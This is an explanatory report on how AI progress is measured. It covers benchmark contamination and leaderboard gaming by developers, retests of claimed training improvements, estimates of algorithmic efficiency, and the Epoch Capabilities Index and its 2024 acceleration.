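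FrontierMath also raised suspicions of inflated scores, because OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to many of the problems and solutions. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems in the old version of Tier 4, and only Epoch AI has the other 20. If OpenAI had trained its models on the 28 problems it has, they should do better on those than on the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved only 18% of the problems OpenAI has, but 50% of the others.

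The next model showed the same pattern on Tier 4. In *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on the Tier 4 problems whose solutions OpenAI holds and 55% on those Epoch held back. On Tiers 1 to 3 it did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI holds, scoring 52% against 42% on the rest. The smaller group there had only about 50 problems, so the ten-point gap could easily be chance. These results are evidence against a large advantage from OpenAI's access, but they don't rule out a small one, because the problems Epoch held back may be easier. Results from another company's models, which had access to neither group, would show any difference in difficulty.

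Epoch's newer benchmark does not use an answer key. It consists of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved when Epoch chose them. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch links published solutions to proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By late October 2026, people or models had solved 17 of the problems, and Epoch notes that every solution came after the training cut-off of the models it had tested. A wrong key or a leaked answer therefore cannot distort such a result. The drawback is that nobody knows beforehand how hard an open problem is or whether a solution is within reach.

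### Private testing on the Chatbot Arena

Some leaderboards rank models by popularity instead of checking their answers against a key. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them. A high ranking brings publicity, and the company that runs the site lets developers test models there privately before release.

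*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), argued that this arrangement favoured a few large companies. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the Arena in the months before it released Llama 4, and that developers could choose which results became public. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with openly available parameters had together received about 30%. In their experiment, training a model on a mixture with a large share of Arena conversations raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% but did not improve its score on the academic test MMLU. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

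How much a developer gains by picking the highest-rated of 27 variants depends on why their ratings differ. If all the variants are equally good and each receives 3,000 votes, each rating has a random error of about 6 points. The highest rating will then be about 13 points too high on average, so that variant would appear to beat an equally good rival 52% to 48%. An error of this size can change a model's rank among close rivals, but it cannot move a mediocre model to first place.

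The Arena replied similarly, saying that its rules on private testing were public and open to every developer, that the paper greatly overstated the effect of selection, and that a model's public rating rests on new votes cast after its release. New votes correct for luck, because a variant that scored well by chance won't keep doing so, but they don't correct for real differences in how well variants please voters. If a developer tries 27 styles of answer and keeps the most popular one, that style will still be the most popular after a million more votes, whether or not the model has become any better at the underlying tasks.

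Llama 4 is an example of that larger effect. When Meta announced its Maverick model in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which put it in second place. The rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation and for the Arena's voters, which wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. Meta released a different version to the public. The Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it changed its own rules. It then added the released version, which came 32nd. Luck among equal variants could not produce a drop that large.

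### Which results developers announce

A developer can also give a misleading picture with accurate scores by choosing which ones to show. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 benchmarks across 11 developers' announcements of 139 models during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model.

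Even the most popular benchmark, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the tenth most popular appeared in about a quarter. Buyers comparing two new models from different companies will therefore often find few scores that both companies have published. AIME 2025 is also one of the tests on which Cheng and colleagues found that familiarity had raised scores.

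Developers also disagree about what a given benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench was introduced as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or the ability to act as an agent. xAI moved it from "coding" in one release to "cost-efficient intelligence" in another.

Some of this variety is harmless. The 139 models include systems that produce images, audio or video, which need different tests from a chatbot. Baack and colleagues left out the longer technical documents in which developers often publish more results, and they could not see unpublished scores. They show that companies have a lot of freedom to choose which scores to report, but not how often a company has used it to hide a poor result.

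The freedom to choose which benchmarks to report could distort the picture of progress even if every published number is correct. Suppose a company tests its new model on 20 benchmarks, and the gains over the old model average 5 points with a standard deviation of 5. If it announces only the five largest gains, their average will be about 11 points, more than double the average across all 20. It may pick a different five at the next release, so a reader who judged progress from the announcements would see gains of about 11 points every time. To avoid this, a forecaster has to fix the list of benchmarks in advance and find results for every model on it, including models whose makers did not announce them.

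Developers have also continued to cite benchmarks with known errors. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that 29% (±3.7 percentage points) had answers that published research directly contradicted. If that rate holds for all the chemistry, biology and medicine questions, which make up about 18% of the exam, then about 5% of the exam's questions have disputed answers. More than 60% of the 2025 announcements that cited the exam came after the review.

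## Checks on improvements claimed in research papers

Most papers that propose a new way to build or train a model report that it beats older methods. If all those gains were real and added up, models would improve much faster than they do. When other researchers check a claim by rerunning both the old and new methods under equal conditions, the gain often shrinks or disappears.

### How a comparison can favour the new method

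Researchers compare a new method with a baseline, usually an older method or an unmodified model. The baseline is weak if they ran it with an outdated recipe or copied a poor result from an earlier paper. They may also tune the two methods unequally. Training depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves a model's parameters. If researchers try fifty combinations of settings for the new method and only one for the old, the new method will usually score higher.

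Another fault is running each method only once. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the training data or the words a model samples in its answers. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, and two equally good methods each get one run, the new one will appear at least 5 points better about a quarter of the time. Researchers can also choose settings by their scores on the test set, which adds the best-of-many excess described earlier. All of this can happen without dishonesty, since people naturally keep working on their own method until it beats the alternatives.

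Such faults are older than language models. In metric learning, where programs learn to place similar images close together, papers had reported large gains for years. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave and colleagues compared the methods under equal conditions and found that the real improvements were marginal. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and found that most did not help. They suggested that many of the changes had worked only in the code or on the tasks of the original papers.

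### Retests of transformer changes and optimisers

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications. They trained each 1.2-billion-parameter version on the same 23 billion tokens, in the same order and with the same general settings, and averaged its accuracy over twelve benchmarks. Three runs of the unmodified model had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Six modifications beat the unmodified model by more than two standard deviations, six did worse by more than two, and seven made no clear difference.

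Only two of the improvements remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Softpick added 0.9 points and HybridNorm added 0.7, but when Zhao and colleagues tried HybridNorm with 3 billion parameters, training broke down in all three attempts. Even these two results are less certain than the statistics suggest, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. Softpick has the better support, since each of its three runs scored higher than all three baseline runs.

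Good ideas could also fail under this design. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the learning rate separately for each modification, so one that needed a different rate from the baseline was at a disadvantage. This disadvantage is unlikely to explain the worst failures. One modification, Sigmoid Attention, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy by 16 points, a drop that reporting only the loss would have hidden.

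An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters. The standard one is AdamW, and many papers claim that a newer optimiser reaches the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, and tuned each one separately. For each, they began with settings like those in its original paper, changed one at a time and kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, until no further change helped. They repeated this for several model sizes and amounts of data, then used the trends to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

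Weak baselines explained much of the claimed advantage. In a recipe that several of the papers had used for AdamW, changing the learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast, and for the largest models the figure fell to about 1.1. At that size, the newer optimisers no longer improved benchmark results. With the most training data, models averaged 67.2% with AdamW and 67.0% with Muon, one of the leading alternatives. Wen and colleagues measured speed by the amount of training data needed, which leaves out differences in the time per step. The more complicated optimisers can take up to 10% longer per step, which would cancel most of a 1.1-fold advantage.

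It is uncertain whether the advantage disappears completely at commercial scale. Wen and colleagues extrapolate that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but the largest models they tested had 1.2 billion. They also found that the advantage grew with more data when model size was fixed. The Chinese developer Moonshot used a variant of Muon for its large model Kimi K2, so at least one company thought it worthwhile. Another team that compared optimisers at about the same time ranked them differently, which Wen and colleagues attribute mainly to smaller batches of data and less thorough tuning.

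### Retests of reasoning models

After DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, many groups used reinforcement learning to improve small open models at mathematics. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested these models on the same software and hardware, with settings suited to each. They ran each model ten times on the 30-problem AIME contests and the 40-problem AMC contest, and three times on larger benchmarks such as MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems.

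On AIME 2024, one more correct answer is worth 3.3 points, and the standard deviation between runs of the same model was mostly between 3 and 8 points. Changing only the computers changed one model's score by up to 8 points. A paper that reports a single run can therefore show a large gain that comes from chance or from the computers used.

Most of the models that started from a small distilled version of R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, showed no clear gain. The makers of the three Open-RS models had reported improvements of 10 to 15%, but in the retest these models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, while their starting model scored 28.7%. Ten runs on so few problems could easily miss a real gain of 2 or 3 points, but the models did not improve on MATH-500 either, which is much less noisy. DeepScaleR was the exception, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on AIME 2025, where the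 starting model scored 22.3%.

Reinforcement learning improved models more when they had not already learned to reason. The next table shows the retest results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and for versions of it that others trained further.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7% | 10.7% | 76.9% |
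| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% | 76.5% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| Alibaba's own tuned version | 15.7% | 10.7% | 82.9% |

All three retrained models gained at least 12 points on MATH-500, but none matched the score of Alibaba's own version. LIMR gained 10 points on AIME 2024 and none on AIME 2025, and Oat-Zero's results were similar. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as overfitting to the 2024 contest. That is plausible, but the 2025 problems were also harder for the original model, so the training may just help less on hard problems.

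Models trained to imitate a larger model's worked solutions did better. One of them, OpenThinker, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, while the Qwen model used for comparison scored 12.3% and 7.3%. This shows that the retest could detect large gains where they existed. It does not show that imitation is generally better than reinforcement learning, because these models learned from a stronger teacher.

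An advantage can also shrink as training continues. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a version in which a second model chooses the training problems. Over 12 seeds, the second version led by 3 points after a quarter of the training budget but by only 0.9 points at the end. A more cautious calculation put the final lead between −0.4 and 2.2 points, so it may be zero. Wen and colleagues likewise found that the ranking of optimisers can change late in training, and they recommend comparing only finished runs.

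### Random rewards that raised scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual reward for a correct answer with increasingly useless ones and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with each.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
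| Chance, half the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. A researcher who tested a new reward only on this model might credit it with an improvement that random rewards could have produced. Many papers of the time relied mainly on Qwen models. When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, random rewards usually brought no gain and sometimes lowered scores.

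The researchers traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write Python code in its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before training, about 65% of its answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, while answers without code were right 28.0% of the time. After training with spurious rewards, the share with code rose to around 90%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the total score by about 8 points, from 49.4% to 57.6%, so more frequent code alone cannot account for the 21-point gain.

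In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues suggest why random rewards strengthen existing habits. The training algorithm clips each update, so it stops pushing a token's probability up or down once it has changed by a set proportion. If the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability, a token with a probability of 90% can reach the lower limit but not the upper one, which would be 108%. Random rewards push the probability up and down about equally often, but clipping cuts short only the downward pushes. Words and habits that were already likely therefore tend to become more likely.

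Contamination is a rival explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes similar experiments with random and inverted rewards. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, also support this explanation. Every reward except the correct one changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers of the network that it links to recalling memorised answers. However, it treats as leaked every question that the model gets right only after training, which assumes much of what it needs to prove.

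Contamination does not explain other experiments so well. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle but not on other tasks. *Checking the Checkers* describes another study in which stronger models benefited even outside the Qwen family, and the bias from clipping was too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how much the model's answers vary. The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. In results cited by *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), they raised Qwen2.5-Math's scores when it trained on mathematics, but when it trained on general conversations, its MATH score rose little and its AMC score fell.

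Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a simpler objection, that several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, measured their original models badly. They argue that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training. *Spurious Rewards* reported a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues, including Prabhu, measured 64.3% for the same model. Against the higher baseline, the final score is only 6.5 points better with random rewards and 14.2 points better with correct rewards. These differences are rough because the two groups used different prompts and software. *Spurious Rewards* also reported that the model was so sensitive to prompts that even an irrelevant one sometimes raised its initial score.

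Much of the gain from random rewards therefore probably came from getting the model to use abilities or memories it already had. *Checking the Checkers* treats the exact mechanism as an open question. There is less controversy about the practical advice to test any new reward on several families of models and on problems newer than all the models.

### How progress continues when many claims fail

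AI can progress quickly even if most of the improvements claimed in papers fail, because developers can adopt only the ones that work. Suppose developers try 100 published ideas in a year and only five work, each cutting the compute needed for a given result by a fifth. Together, the five would cut it to about a third of the original amount.

In practice, improvements overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared a modern transformer with the older LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the efficiency gains from each change between the two predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but making all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. A forecast that multiplied published gains would therefore be too optimistic even if every published figure were correct.

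Retests also cover only part of what developers do, because they mostly use small models and published methods, while frontier companies keep many of their methods secret. To measure overall progress, researchers estimate the growth in algorithmic efficiency, whichever methods produced it.

### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency disagree

Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually collect models from different years, with their training compute and performance, and estimate how much of the improvement compute explains. They credit the rest to better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes the usual assumption as

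*C* = *A* · *T*

where *C* is an index of capability, *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. If capability has grown 30-fold and compute 10-fold, *A* must have grown threefold. Economists estimate productivity in the same way, as the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain. The weakness is that *A* absorbs everything the researchers left out, including better training data. When they measure capability by benchmark scores, it absorbs score inflation too, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for MMLU.

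Ho and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to hundreds of language models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the Ho team estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had fallen 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 online essay, cites two similar figures, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about threefold from an analysis of prices, corrected for cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one figure is a guess and another measures what customers pay.

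Later estimates are much higher. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the rate at about sixfold a year, using results on many benchmarks. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, put it at 16- to 60-fold. Over two years, these rates compound very differently:

| Yearly gain | Gain after two years |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9-fold |
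| 6-fold | 36-fold |
| 16-fold | 256-fold |
| 60-fold | 3,600-fold |

The estimates partly measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked at how well models predict text, which leaves out most of what developers gain from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though each answer costs more. An estimate based on recent benchmark scores will include that gain, along with any inflation in the scores. The MIRI figure measures how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on a larger model's answers without counting the compute used to produce the larger model. The frontier itself may advance much more slowly.

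Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. For example, newer models are usually also larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of size. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this could reduce the measured progress about tenfold. Spread over a decade, a tenfold reduction would lower the yearly rate by only about a fifth, so it matters much more for the historical total than for a forecast of next year.

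### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues investigated which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time and measured how much more or less compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even with generous allowances for improvements they had not tested, the total gain at small scale was under 100-fold.

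They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. This happens when loss falls as a power of compute for both designs but faster for one of them. With invented exponents of 0.10 for the transformer and 0.08 for the LSTM, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute requires a 17.8-fold increase for the LSTM to match its loss, so the advantage grows by a factor of about 1.8 each time.

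Extended to the compute of typical notable models in 2023, the measured trends give these gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Kaplan's balance of model size and data to Hoffmann's | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues compare the gains on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. On that scale, the transformer and the better balance of model size and data account for 88% of the total. Ho and colleagues' figure is still 6.5 times as large as that total. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens or many small inventions might explain the difference.

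The 352-fold figure depends on a very long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. The LSTM baseline may also have been weak. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have helped the LSTM. When they made the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, the two big changes still accounted for most of the total. The exact multiple is doubtful, but the finding that a few changes mattered most is more secure.

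Better data may have mattered more in recent years. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, compares the training data and model designs of 2019 with those of 2025 and finds that data contributed more. They call it naive to conclude from this that design work was much less important. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. The two findings also cover different periods. The transformer was already in use by 2019, so it could not contribute to any later gain.

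If some methods help only at scale, small retests can make a method look better or worse than it would in a large model. The optimisers that Wen and colleagues tested lost most of their advantage as models grew, whereas the transformer's increased. A laboratory with little compute might reject the next invention like the transformer because it looks unremarkable in a small model.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient design, called a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token. Measured against an LSTM, the efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute increases. Measured against an ordinary transformer, they are twice as efficient at every scale. A forecaster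 who projected the 63% forward would be assuming a continued flow of new inventions, although the design never changes in this series.

For the same reason, a slowdown in compute could also slow algorithmic progress, which forecasters often treat as a separate source of growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*

Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. However, the same paper suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If compute had been fixed, they might have looked for and found other kinds of improvement. The historical record cannot settle this, because compute grew throughout the period.

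## Trends fitted to many benchmarks at once

Measuring a long trend takes many benchmarks, because each one can only distinguish between models within a narrow range of ability. OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was far more capable. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) use such examples in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to argue for placing many tests on one scale. Epoch AI, where several of them work, uses their method to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic maintains its own version.

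### How overlapping models link the tests

Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. As ability increases, the score follows an S-shaped curve from near 0% to near 100%. The slope is steep when the tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

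In an invented case, model A took only an easy test, model C took only a hard one, and model B took both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | not taken | 50% |

Rearranging the formula gives α(*C* − *D*) as the natural logarithm of the odds, score/(1 − score). If both slopes are 1 and the easy test's difficulty is 0, A's ability is 0 and B's is 2. B's 12% on the hard test means that test's difficulty is 2 above B's ability, at 4, so C's ability is also 4. This places A and C on the same scale even though they have no test in common. The formula predicts that C would score 98% on the easy test and A 2% on the hard one.

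These positions depend on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, its difficulty and C's ability would both be 3. These values fit all four scores equally well but halve C's lead over B. A second model of different ability with results on both tests would show which slope is right. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with results on fewer than four benchmarks.

The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. A program searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The formula doesn't include release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't assume a steady rise in ability over time.

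The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fixed them by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points.

### The record since 2023

The best ECI score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering.

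The best score was 150 at GPT-5's release and would have reached 165 by Astra's release at 14 points a year, or 166.6 at Epoch's earlier estimate of 15.5 points a year. Astra scored 167, which is on trend or slightly ahead of it. The scores of other leading models in 2026 have margins of about 3 points either way, so one new model's score isn't enough to tell which rate is right.

Shorter periods are even less reliable. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, and by the end of July the record had risen by less than a point, to Claude Fable 5's 162.5. Astra then raised it by about 4.5 points at once. Someone who looked only at the three months before Astra might have concluded that progress had stalled.

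Epoch used the same scale to estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. To find how much extra compute raises ability, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where the training methods stayed the same. Their estimate implies that ability would still rise by 0.3 units a year if training compute stopped growing, just over half of the 0.55 units a year they measured for the frontier. But the results differ widely between the three generations, and the plausible range runs from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

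### The change of pace in 2024

To test whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It compared one straight line fitted to those 17 points with two lines that meet at a bend, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. The best fit had the bend on 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it, roughly 1.9 times as fast.

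The two-line version has more adjustable numbers, so it was bound to fit better. Two standard criteria that penalise extra numbers still favoured it, by factors of 13.5 and 5.7. When Epoch repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, the speed-up had a 90% interval of 1.3- to 3.1-fold, and the date could lie anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. So an acceleration is likely, but its size and date are uncertain. The penalties are somewhat too small, because they count the date as one extra number, while searching thousands of dates gives more chances to find a bend by luck. Epoch did not compare the bend with smooth exponential growth, so the acceleration may have been gradual.

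Ho and colleagues found almost the same result, a 1.95-fold acceleration in April 2024, but this adds little independent support because both analyses draw on Epoch's collection of scores. They also tested their method on simulated histories with known rates of progress. With moderate noise, it detected a true doubling of the rate within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the histories that had none, so they recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations that need further study.

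Part of the bend may be a single jump. The table uses scores from Epoch's later edition of the index, together with Astra's 167.

| From | To | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 3.8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | o1 (December 2024) | 12.7 | 26 |
| o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 7.3 | 11 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 17 | 16 |

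GPT-4 was well ahead of its time, and the record hardly moved for a year afterwards. Then the first reasoning models brought a burst of progress. Two connected lines cannot represent a sudden jump, so fitting them to the data partly turns the jump into a steeper slope that begins earlier. This may be why the fitted bend comes five months before the first reasoning model.

But a single burst cannot explain all of the acceleration. After the burst, from o1 to Astra, the best score rose by about 14 points a year, compared with 8.3 before the bend. This faster pace has lasted for more than a year and a half. The ECI shows no clear second acceleration, which counts against claims that AI is already speeding up its own development dramatically.

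Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood in September 2024 and found that it underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date because it was the worst moment for such a forecast. The scale summarises past progress and cannot be used to predict a new training method.

Epoch has since looked at a wider set of measures in its report "Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?" and found acceleration in three of the four, according to Tech Jack Solutions, an online publisher.

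### Bends on a scale with no natural unit

A one-point gain on a benchmark may represent a large advance in one part of the scale and a small one in another, depending on which tasks the designers happened to include. Suppose a model learns to solve tasks one level harder each year. The first test below has 20 tasks at each of five levels, and the second has 5, 10, 50, 25 and 10 tasks at those levels.

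| Year | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 15% |
| 3 | 60% | 65% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The first test shows steady progress, while the second shows a leap in the third year and then a slowdown. Neither can be called correct, because nobody knows whether the five levels are equally far apart. If bends in the curve depend on how the scale is designed, the claim that progress nearly doubled in speed may reflect the scale more than the models.

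Combining tests cancels such distortions only if they are unrelated, and they probably aren't. Designers usually write tests that separate the best models of the day, so tasks cluster around the same levels of difficulty, and they favour subjects with answers that are easy to mark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Reasoning models are especially good at these, so an index with more writing or office work might have shown a smaller burst in late 2024. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the yearly gain usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units. This shows that the trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, but the check would not detect a bias that most of them share.

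The scale also conflicts with the views of many users, who found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On the scale, the earlier step is only 0.6 units and the later one is about 1.0. Ho and colleagues suggest that the later change was less noticeable because there were many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and they warn that scores for early models are unreliable. It is hard to tell whether the users or the index is more accurate, because there is no outside standard for the size of a step.

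The best reply is that the ECI is less arbitrary than a percentage score. Under the formula, a given gain in ability multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale. Shifting the whole scale or multiplying it by a constant preserves that property and cannot create a bend in the trend. Stretching only one part of the scale would make the formula fit worse on any benchmark that spans that part.

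That reply holds only as far as the data can determine the curve's shape. Each benchmark covers a short range of ability and has its own slope, and adjusting that slope can offset much of a mild stretch in the scale, as it did for the hard test in the invented case. Ho and colleagues also tried straight lines cut off at 0% and 100% instead of S-shaped curves, and these fitted about equally well. The scores therefore rule out extreme changes to the scale but not mild ones.

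METR's time horizons offer more reassurance because their unit, hours of human work, has a meaning outside AI. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale closely tracks the logarithm of the horizon (*R*² = 0.85). That correlation alone proves little, since any two quantities that rise with time will correlate. But Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's data in October 2024. Both measures show progress speeding up that year, but by different amounts, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the figure of 1.9.

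### Whether one number is enough

The ECI treats ability as a single quantity, an assumption statisticians call unidimensionality. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that, under this assumption, hardly any systematic differences should remain for other skills to explain once you know where a system stands on the scale.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested this with methods psychologists use to study general intelligence. He took 19 models with results on five benchmarks and found the weighted sum of scores that best captured the differences between models. It captured 90% of them, while the equivalent figure in people is usually 40 to 60%.

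Some of that agreement arises because later models are better at everything. Two unrelated skills will look closely linked if both improve every year. When Krakauer removed the time trend from each benchmark, the share fell to 77%, so models that do unusually well for their date on one test tend to do so on the others. This supports using one number as a rough summary.

Krakauer also reports that the common factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the differences among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four since September 2024. The last figure is weak evidence of a decline, because even if four models had random scores on four tests, the factor would explain more than half of the differences on average. Saturation could also lower the share, because scores bunched near 100% differ mainly by chance. Krakauer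 calls the results for small samples provisional.

The evidence for secondary skills is stronger than the evidence for the decline. After removing the common factor, Krakauer found that results on hard mathematics and science questions were still correlated, as were results on simpler arithmetic and programming. Models relatively strong in one group tended to be weaker in the other. Ho and colleagues found differences between companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted, whereas several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. They cite another analysis of nearly the same data in which the second most important factor was "Claudiness", meaning strong programming combined with weak vision and mathematics.

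The ranking of recent models also changes from test to test. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, beats Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 69.9% to 61.2% on the programming benchmark FrontierSWE v2, but Carbon leads by 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. These are company figures reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

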